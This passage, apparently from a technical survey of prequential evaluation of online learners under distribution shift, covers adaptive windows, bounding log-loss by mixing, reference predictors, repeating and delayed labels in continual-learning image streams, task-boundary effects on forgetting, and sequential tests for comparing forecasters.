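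In their experiments, the best fixed window for choosing a model, out of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods, depended heavily on the data. In estimating the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, 64 weeks was best, with an excess error of 0.0017, against 0.0024 for the adaptive method and 0.0067 for a one-week window. For apartment prices in Dubai, 4 months was best, with an error of 0.069, against 0.071 for the adaptive method and 0.095 for 256 months. The adaptive method was not the best in either case, but it avoided the large errors that a badly chosen window produces.

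Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers*, use an older adaptive window called ADWIN. The window grows until the average of some older part differs from that of the rest by more than chance would explain, then drops that part. Its only setting is a confidence level. On 45,312 records from an Australian electricity market, a fixed window of 100 fluctuated heavily, a window of 10,000 smoothed out most of the variation, and a window of 1,000 looked most like ADWIN. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses no explicit window and estimates the current level by wavelet denoising, which separates changes at many time scales from noise.

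Adaptive windows can make two learners harder to compare. If the evaluator runs ADWIN separately on A's and B's losses, it may keep 1,000 steps for one and 3,000 for the other, so the two averages cover different data. Han and colleagues instead apply their window to the difference between the two losses. This also allows a longer window when a change affects both learners equally, because the difference then stays constant.

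### Rare, very large losses

Log-loss has no upper limit. If a learner gives an outcome a probability of one in a million and it occurs, the loss is 19.9 bits, about the same as for guessing 20 coin tosses. Sixteen such outcomes add more than the 300 bits that separate A from B. Such outcomes are particularly likely after a shift, because a learner that has long been right becomes very confident in a rule that may suddenly be false. A few mislabelled items have the same effect. Each such loss has more influence on the average in a shorter window, and in a 100-step window it raises the average by 0.2 bits.

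The standard remedy is to mix the forecast with a small share $\varepsilon$ of a uniform distribution. For two outcomes,

$$\tilde p_t(y)=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_t(y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every outcome has probability at least 0.005, so no loss can exceed about 7.6 bits. The mixture keeps at least 99% of each outcome's original probability, so it adds at most $-\log_2 0.99$, or 0.015 bits, to the loss at any step. With two outcomes, the most it can add is about half that.

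Mixing a learner's predictions with a uniform distribution can shorten the code. Suppose one binary label in a thousand is wrong, and a learner gives every correct label a probability of 0.999999. Its average loss is 0.020 bits per label, nearly all from the wrong labels. With 1% mixing the average drops to 0.015 bits, and someone who knew the true rate of wrong labels would lose 0.011. For this learner, 1% mixing shortens the code if the learner is badly wrong more than about once in 1,700 steps.

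The mixture is still a forecast issued in advance, so its total is a valid code length. Capping the recorded losses at 7.6 bits does not give a valid code length, because the learner's probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.000001 would then count as 0.999999 and 0.005, which add up to 1.005. Over 1,000 such steps, the capped total would be about 7 bits too low.

A constant share keeps adding a little loss throughout the stream. If the share at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, mixing adds at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits over $n$ steps, or 13.3 bits over 10,000. But the limit on a single loss then rises with time, reaching 14.3 bits at step 10,000, so a learner gets the least protection when the change comes after a long run. The limit also rises with the number of outcomes, and is 16.6 bits for 1,000 classes and a 1% share.

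Mixing also shrinks the score difference between forecasts of rare events. If the event happens, forecasts of one in a million and one in a thousand lose 19.9 and 10.0 bits, but after 1% mixing they lose 7.6 and 7.4. When that difference matters, as it can for dangerous events, the evaluator should report the unmixed total too.

Limiting the loss also helps with choosing a window. Han and colleagues prove a guarantee for their adaptive window that assumes a bounded loss, but plain log-loss is unbounded. They note that the guarantee still holds if very large losses are rare enough, though this is hard to count on after a change point. A mixed forecast keeps the loss bounded, as the original guarantee assumes.

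### Harder data or a worse learner

Loss over a well-chosen window can rise even when the learner is working correctly. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.95, and at some point that probability drops to 0.7. A perfect predictor uses the correct probability both before and after the change. A second predictor always gives 1 a probability of 0.8.

| Coin's probability of 1 | Loss of perfect predictor (bits per toss) | Loss of the forecaster who says 0.8 | Excess of that forecaster |
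|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.422 | 0.136 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.041 |

The perfect predictor's loss triples because the coin has become harder to predict. A detector that monitors the loss would raise an alarm, but retraining couldn't help. The other forecaster's loss more than doubles as well, although its forecast of 0.8 is closer to the truth after the change than before it.

An error rate can also change when only the class proportions do. Suppose a spam filter catches 80% of spam and wrongly blocks 5% of genuine messages. If spam rises from 10% to 40% of the mail, the error rate goes from 6.5% to 11%, although the filter treats each kind of message as before. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor the rate for each class separately. In their experiments, a detector that did so, with a separate memory for each class, raised no excess false alarms when only the class proportions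 changed, unlike detectors that monitored the error rate. But a short window may contain no examples of a rare class, and then that class's rate is undefined. Stable rates also don't show that the filter's probabilities are still right. When spam becomes four times as common, the same suspicious message is more likely to be spam, so a filter that still reports the old probability has avoidable log-loss.

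For log-loss, the evaluator can subtract the loss of a reference predictor on the same outcome:

$$r_t=\ell_t-\ell^{\text{ref}}_t=\log_2\frac{p^{\text{ref}}_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}$$

The unavoidable part of the loss cancels, as in any comparison of two totals. The sum of $r_t$ over a window is the difference between two code lengths, both conditional on the data before the window.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, show how much comparison with a reference model can change the conclusion. They estimated when each language model's knowledge of financial facts ends and tested the models on company earnings announced before and after that point. The models were fixed, so this was not a prequential test. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the error in forecasting earnings, as a fraction of the share price, rose from 0.0014 to 0.0030. But the error of an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose slightly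 more on the same questions, so the later period was harder to forecast. When Sol had to recall announced earnings without any documents, its success rate fell from 87% to 31%. The older model's rate fell by only about 9 points, which leaves about 47 points of Sol's drop, as we would expect if Sol had never seen the later results.

The drawback is that $r_t$ also changes when the reference gets better or worse. In the coin example, if the reference always predicts 0.8, the perfect predictor's advantage shrinks from 0.136 to 0.041 bits per toss. Only the reference's accuracy has changed, but it looks as if the perfect predictor got worse.

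A strong reference reduces this problem, but it may have information that the learner couldn't have had. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated language models month by month on web pages from 2013 to 2024. To allow for some months being harder than others, they subtracted the log-loss of a model trained on data from the whole period. This reference was trained on later months, so nobody could have used it to forecast at the time. Its loss wasn't a lower limit either, because one continually updated model had a loss 0.011 nats per token lower on the month it had just trained on, though with twice as many training tokens. On earlier months, that model's loss was 0.082 nats higher than the reference's.

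Some forecasting benchmarks compute the reference from the competing systems' scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average score of all the systems on each question, so a system's adjusted score improves whenever weaker systems join the comparison. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, computed its official score until March 2026 by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty, so the score's accuracy depended on that estimate. Bifet and colleagues use a very simple reference, a blind baseline that always predicts the most common recent label.

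Comparing two learners can sometimes separate difficulty from skill without any assumption about the source. After the change, B loses 0.4 bits per step on average, so the unavoidable loss is at most 0.4, up to sampling noise. A loses 1.0, so at least 0.6 of its loss is avoidable. Before the change, A lost only 0.5 bits per step, so at most 0.5 was avoidable. A has therefore become worse at predicting this stream, however hard the data were in either period. B's loss fell from 0.6 to 0.4, but the data may simply have become easier.

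## Repeating labels, late labels and forgetting

Suppose a stream has two labels, and each label is the same as the previous one with probability 0.9. A forecaster that ignores the inputs and always gives the last label probability 0.9 loses an average of 0.47 bits per step. A calibrated classifier that reads the input and is right 85% of the time loses 0.61. The forecaster therefore has the shorter code, although it would be useless on a single item taken out of the stream.

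Copying the latest known label works only when that label is recent. The label from ten steps ago matches the current one 55% of the time, so a forecaster with no newer label incurs a loss of 0.99 bits by copying it.

| Age of the newest known label | Copying it (bits) | Classifier (bits) | Both combined (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 2 steps | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

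The forecaster in the last column combines the newest known label with the classifier's guess by Bayes' rule, assuming that the classifier's mistakes are independent of whether the label repeats. When the previous label is known, its log-loss is much lower than that of either part, but its accuracy is 90%, the same as the copier's. When the previous label and the guess disagree, the previous label is right 61% of the time, so the forecaster always chooses it. Compared with copying, using the input therefore improves the log-loss but not the accuracy.

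### Blind classifiers on real streams

Online continual learning is the study of models, usually neural networks, that train in one pass over a changing stream. Researchers mostly report online accuracy, the share of correct predictions on the immediately next items. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much of this accuracy can come from repeating labels.

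They used two streams of photographs in chronological order. CGLM has about 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks. CLOC, which appeared in earlier sections, has 39 million geotagged photographs and about 712 possible locations. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), which introduced CGLM, goes through the CLOC photographs one at a time and tests the learner on the next image in the stream.

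Hammoud and colleagues' blind classifier ignores the photographs and predicts the most common of the last few labels. On CGLM it did best by copying the last label, which was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC it did best with the last ten labels and was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for their random baseline. Labels probably repeat because people upload several photographs of the same place in a row.

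On CGLM, a forecaster that gives the last label probability 0.5 and splits the rest equally among the other landmarks loses 7.7 bits per photograph, compared with 13.4 for uniform guessing.

A neural network can also exploit the repetition, and Hammoud and colleagues designed one, OverAdapt, to do so. It keeps a pretrained network's image features fixed and trains only the final layer, using only the newest images. They compared its online accuracy with its retention, meaning the final model's accuracy on held-out images from the whole stream.

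| Training method | CGLM online | CGLM retained | CLOC online | CLOC retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt: newest images, final layer only | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Newest images, whole network | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Random sample of all past images, whole network | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

Most of the difference comes from training on the newest images, and much less comes from the choice of layers to train. OverAdapt has the best online accuracy of the three on both streams, even though it has forgotten nearly everything by the end.

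### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues propose testing further ahead as a remedy. After training on item $t$, the learner predicts item $t+1+S$ instead of item $t+1$. It sees that item's photograph, but the newest label it has trained on comes from $S+1$ items earlier. When $S=0$, this measure is ordinary online accuracy.

They set $S$ to the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing. A smaller shift would leave some repetition to exploit, and a larger one would allow more time for the distribution to drift between training and testing. This gave a shift of 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC, about 0.05% of each stream. With these shifts, accuracy dropped sharply for the versions that train on the newest images. It hardly changed for the versions that train on a random sample of the past, which were now more accurate.

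How well $S$ is chosen depends on the blind classifier used. A rule that copies the most common recent label can fall to chance while another blind rule, such as one based on the time of day, still beats chance. A low score at a given shift also doesn't show whether the learner was relying on repeated labels or the data had changed in between.

If we sum log-loss instead of counting correct answers, the near-future score is still a code length, but a longer one than necessary. In the two-label stream, a copier that must ignore the last nine labels has a code length of 0.99 bits per step.

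### Is the repetition spurious?

From the coding point of view, the correlations that Hammoud and colleagues call spurious are real structure. The labels do repeat, so a code that uses the repetition is shorter, and a forecaster who notices it predicts the next label better. The prequential total should include this saving in code length.

The disagreement is about which ability to measure. A website that suggests a location for each photograph in an album, just after the user has tagged the previous one, should use the repetition in the labels, so online accuracy suits it. A tool that locates a single photograph has no previous label to use. Its designers should want to know how well it infers the location from the picture, and near-future accuracy is a closer match for that.

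The evaluator can also keep the next-step protocol and use the blind classifier as the reference predictor from the previous section. In the two-label stream, the combined forecaster's loss is 0.15 bits a step lower than the copier's, and the loss of the classifier alone is 0.14 bits a step higher. These differences measure what a learner gains from the inputs when it also has recent labels, so they understate how useful the classifier is to someone who has none.

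### Results on CLOC

In 2022, Bornschein and colleagues computed a prequential code for the 37.1 million CLOC photographs that they could download and decode. The next-step error was typically about 60%, varying by about 10 points along the stream. They report a total code length of 1.33 billion nats, or about 36 per photograph. Guessing uniformly among 712 locations would give only 6.6 nats per photograph, or 0.24 billion in all. A well-calibrated learner that is right 40% of the time can't do five times worse than guessing, so the printed total is almost certainly a mistake. The decimal point may be misplaced, since 0.133 billion nats would be a plausible 3.6 per photograph.

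The advantage of replaying mostly recent items on this stream doesn't depend on this figure. The shortest code came from replay with a "heavy-tailed" probability, which falls by a factor of about 4.5 each time an item's age doubles. This method mostly replays recent photographs but still occasionally picks old ones, whereas replay with an exponentially falling probability almost never picks old ones.

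This preference for recent items has two possible explanations. The relation between photographs and places may be drifting, which would make recent examples more useful for training. Or the network may be overfitting to the latest locations, as OverAdapt does, because its weights are its only record of which labels have just occurred.

The later transformer from Bornschein and colleagues (2024) doesn't have to store recent labels in its weights, because it receives recent photographs and their labels as input. The main version uses the last 512. The table gives its average online accuracy alongside some earlier results that the paper lists for comparison.

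| Method | Online accuracy on CLOC |
|---|---|
| Experience replay | 20% |
| Nearest-neighbour search over past images | 26% |
| Replay streams (2022) | about 38% |
| Transformer, recent labels but no photographs | 18% |
| Transformer, current photograph but no recent examples | 19% |
| Transformer, both, fixed ResNet features | 59% |
| Transformer, both, fixed features from a stronger network | 70% |
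| Transformer, both, all layers trained on the stream | 67% |

The labels alone give 18% accuracy, close to the blind classifier's 17%, and the current photograph alone gives 19%. Together they give 59% with the same image features. Simple copying can't explain this jump. The network most likely finds recent photographs that resemble the new one and reuses their locations. This requires comparing pictures well, but it only works while the related photographs are still among the recent examples. If labels arrived 16,384 photographs late, accuracy would probably fall a long way towards 19%.

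Bornschein and colleagues got worse results when they froze the network's weights partway through and let it rely on its recent examples alone, even when they froze the weights only after 10 million photographs.

Figures from different CLOC papers may not be directly comparable. The original evaluation scored only the photographs from the first new album in each batch, which removes some of the short-term repetition. Most later evaluations score every photograph.

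### Labels that arrive late

In many applications, the newest labels are missing because someone still has to produce them. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who need weeks of checks before they can label a patient's recovery. In its protocol, the learner predicts a batch of new images at each step, then receives the labels for the batch it saw $d$ steps earlier. A system that trains only on the labelled images is therefore in the same position as a learner in a near-future test.

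On CLOC, with batches of 128, such a system had an online accuracy of 20.2% without delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. On CGLM, with batches of 64, a delay of 10 steps lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, and a delay of 100 lowered it by only another 1.5.

Botos and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses mainly to drift and mention repeating labels as a complementary explanation, but repetition seems to matter a lot. On CGLM, a delay of ten steps is 640 images, well past the 256 at which the blind classifier fell to chance, and accuracy falls little at longer delays. On CLOC, even 100 steps are only 12,800 images, fewer than 16,384, and accuracy keeps falling. Drift alone would more naturally produce a steady decline, as on their stream of satellite images, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points as the delay rose from 0 to 10 steps, by another 2.0 from 10 to 50,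 and by another 1.9 from 50 to 100.

Even when labels are late, the inputs arrive on time and can improve predictions. In the two-label stream, the classifier's guess for the previous input matches the current label 78% of the time. If the classifier's errors are independent from step to step, combining that guess with the guess for the current input lowers the loss from 0.61 to 0.48 bits, without any recent label.

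Existing methods for learning from unlabelled data mostly didn't achieve such gains on real streams. Botos and colleagues tested three families of these methods: pseudo-labelling, which trains on the model's own guesses; self-supervised learning, which trains on tasks that need no labels; and test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model to each new batch of inputs. With equal computation, none did noticeably better than training on the late labels alone, apart from small gains on one short stream. Pseudo-labelling and self-supervised learning take twice the computation per step, and using that extra computation for more training steps on old labelled images worked better.

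Their own method uses the new images only to decide what to replay. It predicts the labels of the newest images, then trains on stored images with those labels and similar features. With a delay of 10 steps it recovered all the lost accuracy on CGLM, and with 100 steps it recovered 87%. On CLOC it recovered 16% to 33%. It recovered almost nothing on Yearbook, a stream in which men's appearance changes in the 1970s. The method can only replay what it has stored, so it works well for landmarks, which change little from year to year, and poorly for new fashions.

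When outcomes are late, the evaluator also has to keep track of when each outcome became known. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, predicted each week whether a student active on a course website would be inactive the following week. They trained the model only on outcomes already known and held it fixed for all predictions made at the same moment. Without the second rule, a prediction could benefit from others made at the same moment, and the score would depend on the order in which the computer processed the students.

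Of the 32,815 predictions in the calibration period, they used only the 31,633 whose outcomes had arrived by the end of it. They then fixed the calibration and the main alert thresholds before scoring 49,329 later predictions.

Summed log-losses for simultaneous predictions are still a code length, but the code can be much longer than necessary. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a holiday, and all 30 students in a course become inactive if it happens. A forecaster who gives each student a 50% probability of becoming inactive loses 30 bits, while a single joint forecast for the course would lose 1 bit. The evaluator should not attribute the extra 29 bits to poor knowledge of individual students, because a protocol that requires separate forecasts gives the forecaster no way to express that the students' outcomes are linked.

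### Learners too slow for the stream

A slow learner has the same problem even when labels arrive immediately. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, give the example of a filter for Twitter posts, which then arrived at about 350,000 a minute. If a method needs ten minutes to train on one minute of posts, an old version of the model has to classify about three million posts while the new one trains.

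Their protocol compares each method's computation with that of simple experience replay, which trains on 128 stored images alongside each batch of 128 new ones. They assume that replay just keeps up with the stream. A method that needs $k$ times as much computation finishes an update only every $k$ steps, so it trains on about one batch in $k$ and predicts with its latest finished version in between. A code length normally leaves out computation, but here extra computation makes the forecasts outdated, which increases the code length.

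| Method | Computation relative to replay | Online accuracy on CLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE (different loss for new and replayed images) | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF (keeps outputs close to an earlier model's) | 1.33 | 18.7% |
| RWalk (penalises changes to important weights) | 2 | 16.1% |
| PoLRS (trains three copies to tune the learning rate) | 3 | 13.6% |
| MIR (selects which stored images to replay) | 2.5 | 11.9% |
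| GSS (selects which images to store) | 6 | 9.1% |

Ghunaim and colleagues tested whether the slower methods lost only because they trained on fewer images. They slowed replay down to match each competitor by giving it extra training steps on the same reduced set of images, and replay still won every comparison. They also ran the stream slowly enough for every method to keep up, and gave replay extra steps so that it used the same computation as each competitor. On this slow stream, RWalk beat ordinary replay but lost to replay with matched computation. Replay with matched computation also beat MIR by about 11 points and GSS by about 17.

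These rankings are by online accuracy, so they include whatever each method gained from repeating labels. The blind classifier's 17% on CLOC beats four of the seven methods in the table. The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because the blind classifier uses the labels of the immediately preceding photographs, while the networks have to wait for a batch of 128. Even so, a difference of a few points between two networks on this stream is weak evidence about how well either one classifies photographs from their content.

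One way to keep up is to split learning into a part that takes little compute and a part that takes much more. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) does this with an image network and a simple classifier on top of it. The network already computes image features for every prediction. DuoCL adds products of these features and the labels to running sums, then computes the classifier weights from these sums with a formula, without gradient steps. This takes about 1% of even the smallest computing budget in the paper, so the classifier can learn from every batch. The network itself trains slowly on a sample of recent images. Each time it changes, the old sums no longer match its features, so DuoCL uses the sampled images to estimate a correction to the sums.

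Arockiaraj and colleagues tested replay and DuoCL on CLEAR-100, a set of photographs that follows how everyday objects change over the years. When they cut the budget to a third, replay could train on only one batch in six, so its online accuracy fell from 73.1% to 52.2%, while DuoCL's stayed at 84%. On CLOC, DuoCL was consistently more accurate than a version that never updated the network.

The running sums weight every item equally, regardless of age, as Laplace's rule does without a restart. This suits streams whose images drift while the labels keep their meaning. If the labels changed meaning, the old sums would bias predictions toward the old meanings, and the slow part would have to correct for this.

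### Retention and returning conditions

Forgetting didn't hurt OverAdapt's online accuracy, because forgetting raises next-step loss only if the old conditions come back. Suppose a stream switches between two rules, and learning either from scratch takes 200 bits. Over ten blocks, a learner that overwrites the old rule each time loses 2,000 bits on learning. A learner that keeps both loses 400, plus a few bits per block to recognise which rule applies. If the stream contains only one block of each rule, both learners lose 400 bits, and we can't tell from their totals which one could still use the first rule.

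This follows from the prequential principle, and whether it is a fault depends on the application. A spam filter gains nothing from remembering a fraud that nobody will try again, but many conditions return, and the stream may end before they do.

Hammoud and colleagues argue that retention helps even with adapting to new data. When the networks had time for several updates per step, CosineFC, a method from ordinary continual learning, had the highest near-future accuracy, with 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. Its retention on CGLM was 77%. This is reasonable evidence that remembering old landmarks helps networks recognise them in new photographs, but weaker evidence about streams in which old examples become misleading.

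An evaluator who cares about old conditions can put them back into the stream at the rate expected in use. The examples from these conditions should be new, because a predictor that memorises would do well on exact repeats. The total is still a code length, and the assumption about what will return is explicit.

### How task boundaries change the result

The more common approach is to divide the stream into consecutive tasks and to test the model on earlier tasks after it has trained on later ones. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the error on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, the forgetting on task $j$ is

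$$f_j=M_{T,j}-\min_{j\le k<T}M_{k,j}$$

Forgetting is how much worse the final model does on an earlier task than the best earlier version did. It depends on where the evaluator puts the task boundaries. For example, Laplace's rule can be run on the 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, with a restart after item 500. If the first task also ends at item 500, the rule loses almost nothing on a zero at that point and 9.0 bits on each zero at the end of the stream, so its forgetting is 9.0 bits per item. If the first task ends at item 750, it contains 500 zeros and 250 ones. The rule already predicts the zeros badly by then, so its forgetting is only 0.7 bits per item. The learner, the data and the prequential total are the same wherever the boundary lies.

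Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, found a similar effect on real data. They used 40 weeks of traffic from 100 addresses on a Czech internet provider's network to predict the average duration of connections in the next ten minutes. They split the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and trained the same model with four methods. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

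| Method | Error, 9 / 30 / 44 days | Forgetting, 9 / 30 / 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Plain continued training | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects important weights) | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 |
| LwF | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 |

With 9-day tasks, experience replay forgets the most, even though it is meant to prevent forgetting. With 30-day tasks, all four methods forget almost nothing. With 44-day tasks, plain continued training forgets far more than the others, and replay forgets the second most. Depending on the split, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that replay is harmful, unnecessary or helpful. LwF's results are steadier, with the lowest error on two splits and an error within 0.1 of the lowest on the third.

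Some of the variation probably comes from the units. Filat and colleagues divide the target by its largest value in each task's training data, so a different split also changes the scale of the errors. But the units can't explain all the variation, because the ranking by forgetting changes within each split, where all four methods share the same scale. The experiment covers only one dataset and tasks of fixed length.

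Filat and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. It moves each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between the tasks' data change. By this measure the 9-day split is the most fragile (0.12) and the 44-day split the most stable (0.06). But the errors and forgetting on the 44-day split differ most from those on the other two. A split can therefore be stable under small boundary shifts and still lead to conclusions that would not hold at a different task length.

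## Comparing two learners on a single stream

If learner A's code for a stream is 10 bits shorter than learner B's, that is strong evidence that the outcomes did not follow B's probabilities. But it may be almost no evidence that A is the better learner, because a single outcome that B gave a probability of 1/1000 could account for all 10 bits.

### Testing whether a model is true

Let $P_0$ be a null model, such as a fair coin, and let $Q$ be the prequential code of some learner, such as Laplace's rule. The running ratio of their probabilities is

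$$E_t=\frac{Q(y_1,\dots,y_t)}{P_0(y_1,\dots,y_t)}=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{q_s(y_s)}{p_{0,s}(y_s)}$$

and $\log_2E_t$ is the learner's lead in bits. If the null model is true, the average of the next factor over the possible outcomes is

$$\sum_y p_{0,t}(y)\,\frac{q_t(y)}{p_{0,t}(y)}=\sum_y q_t(y)=1$$

After two wet days, for example, Laplace's rule gives rain a probability of 3/4, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5 if it rains and halves if it doesn't. If rain is as likely as not, these two factors average to 1, so the ratio's expected next value equals its current value. A process with this property is called a martingale. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that the ratio is a martingale for every prequential code, so the learner can be a neural network as well as a counting rule.

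The ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null model at fair odds. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 dollars. The expected wealth stays at one dollar, so the chance of ever getting there is at most 1 in 20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

$$P_0\left(E_t\ge\tfrac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

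The evaluator can therefore reject the null model at the 5% level when the lead over it reaches $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or 4.32 bits. The earlier bound of $2^{-k}$ on the probability of a $k$-bit lead applied at one length, but Ville's inequality covers all lengths at once, so the evaluator can check after every item and stop at any time.

Laplace's rule reaches this lead over a fair coin after eight wet days in a row. If three days in four are wet, its lead is 4.30 bits after 36 days and 4.98 after 40. The evaluator must fix the learner and its settings in advance. Someone who reports the best of 250 runs should require a lead 8 bits larger.

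Polson and colleagues checked the guarantee by simulating fair coins and stopping each run when the ratio reached 20, or after 500 tosses. With an alternative coin that lands 1 with probability 0.65, 4.2% of the runs wrongly rejected the fair coin. This rose to 22.5% when the alternative was the coin that fit best in hindsight. When the tosses did have probability 0.65, the lead should grow by 0.066 bits per toss and reach 4.32 bits, a ratio of 20, after about 66 tosses. The simulated runs took 68 tosses on average, with a standard deviation of 53.

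NML codes lack this property because their probabilities depend on the total length. If the length is fixed beforehand, the ratio to the null is a martingale up to that length. But if the evaluator recomputes the NML code length after each item, the ratio is no longer a martingale. After the outcomes 0, 1, for example, the expected ratio grows by 2.6% at the next step even if the null model is true, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

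Failing to reach 4.32 bits doesn't support the null model. Polson and colleagues also simulated a coin with probability 0.55 and compared a fair-coin null with an alternative that set the probability at 0.80. The null is false, but the alternative is further from the truth and falls behind by about 0.22 bits per toss. The test didn't reject the fair coin within 300 tosses in any of 500 runs.

### When both learners are wrong

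The null model can itself be a learner. The null hypothesis is then that each outcome was drawn from the probabilities this learner issued, which hardly anyone believes of a neural network. In the earlier example, A predicts better for the first 9,000 steps and B does afterwards. At step 9,000, A leads by 900 bits, enough to reject the hypothesis that B's probabilities are the true ones. If nothing else changes, B leads by 60 bits at step 10,600, enough to reject the same hypothesis about A. Both rejections are correct, but neither shows which learner is better.

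Usually both learners are wrong, and the question is which scores better on average. Let $d_t$ be B's loss minus A's at step $t$. The obvious method, a t-test on the mean of these differences, can mislead in several ways.

A t-test on the differences $d_t$ can mislead when they are dependent. Suppose a stream consists of 100 blocks of 100 related items, and $d_t$ is constant within each block, positive in some and negative in others. The 10,000 differences contain only 100 independent values, so the true standard error is ten times what the t-test calculates. If the learners are equally good on average over such blocks, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result about 84% of the time.

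Checking the result repeatedly also makes false positives more likely. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters on 600 independent events. A t-test at the 5% level, run after 150, 300, 450 and 600 events, wrongly favored one forecaster in 12% of simulations.

On a changing stream, the difference in loss between two learners may have no fixed mean to test. The Diebold–Mariano test of 1995, a standard tool in economics, allows for correlation between nearby differences but assumes that their distribution stays the same. The Giacomini–White test of 2006 allows for some change, but it requires the forecasters to use only a fixed-length window of past data, which a network that replays its whole history doesn't do.

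### Sequential tests of the average difference

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, avoid these problems by estimating a different quantity, the average of the differences expected at each step given everything before it:

$$\Delta_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\left[d_i\mid\text{everything before step } i\right]$$

Given the past, the difference between $d_i$ and its expected value has mean zero, even if the data are dependent or their distribution changes. The running sum of these differences is therefore a martingale, and inequalities like Ville's can bound it at all times at once. These bounds give a confidence sequence, which has one interval per step. With 95% probability, every interval contains the $\Delta_t$ for its step.

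The bound requires a limit on the size of the differences. If no difference exceeds $c$ in either direction, their simplest interval extends on each side of the observed average by

$$\frac ct\sqrt{(t+\rho)\ln\frac{t+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\rho$ is a setting fixed beforehand that determines when the interval is tightest. If both learners mix 1% of a uniform distribution into their forecasts of a binary outcome, $c$ is 7.64 bits. With $\rho=1{,}200$, the margin after 10,000 steps is 0.23 bits. A's lead over B is 300 bits at that point, or 0.03 bits per step, far inside the margin. Choe and Ramdas's main method uses the observed variation instead of the worst case. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, its margin would be roughly 0.03 bits, about as large as A's lead.

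Without mixing, log-loss doesn't meet the condition. Choe and Ramdas suggest cutting off very small probabilities, but the score then no longer rewards honest forecasts, which is a reason to prefer mixing. They also offer a rescaled score difference for binary outcomes and a more general method that is valid only in large samples.

They applied the main method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by betting odds. The odds had a lower squared error, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game, a very small advantage that ten years of games were enough to establish.

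Henzi and Ziegel test the stricter hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. For a binary event, the evaluator can calculate both possible score differences as soon as the forecasters announce their probabilities, so the test needs no general limit on the loss. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the other gives 0.8, and the hypothesis is that the 0.6 forecaster is at least as good. The 0.8 forecaster's loss is 1 bit higher if the day is dry and 0.415 bits lower if it rains. A gambler who doubts the hypothesis stakes part of their wealth, losing the stake on a dry day and winning 0.415 times the stake on a wet one. This bet has no expected profit if the chance of rain is at most 70.7%, which is exactly when the 0.6 forecast has an expected log-loss no higher than the 0.8 forecast's. If the hypothesis holds every day, the gambler's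 wealth again reaches 20 times its starting value with probability at most 5%.

Rejecting this hypothesis, however, shows very little. Choe and Ramdas describe a forecaster who is better by 0.1 on every seventh day and worse by 1 on all the others. With enough data, a good test will reject the hypothesis that the other forecaster is at least as good every day, even though the other forecaster is clearly better overall. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test mainly for checking whether a new method beats an established one in at least some situations. They also warn that sequential tests detect real differences less often than fixed-sample tests, though in their study of rain forecasts for four airports both kinds led to largely the same conclusions.

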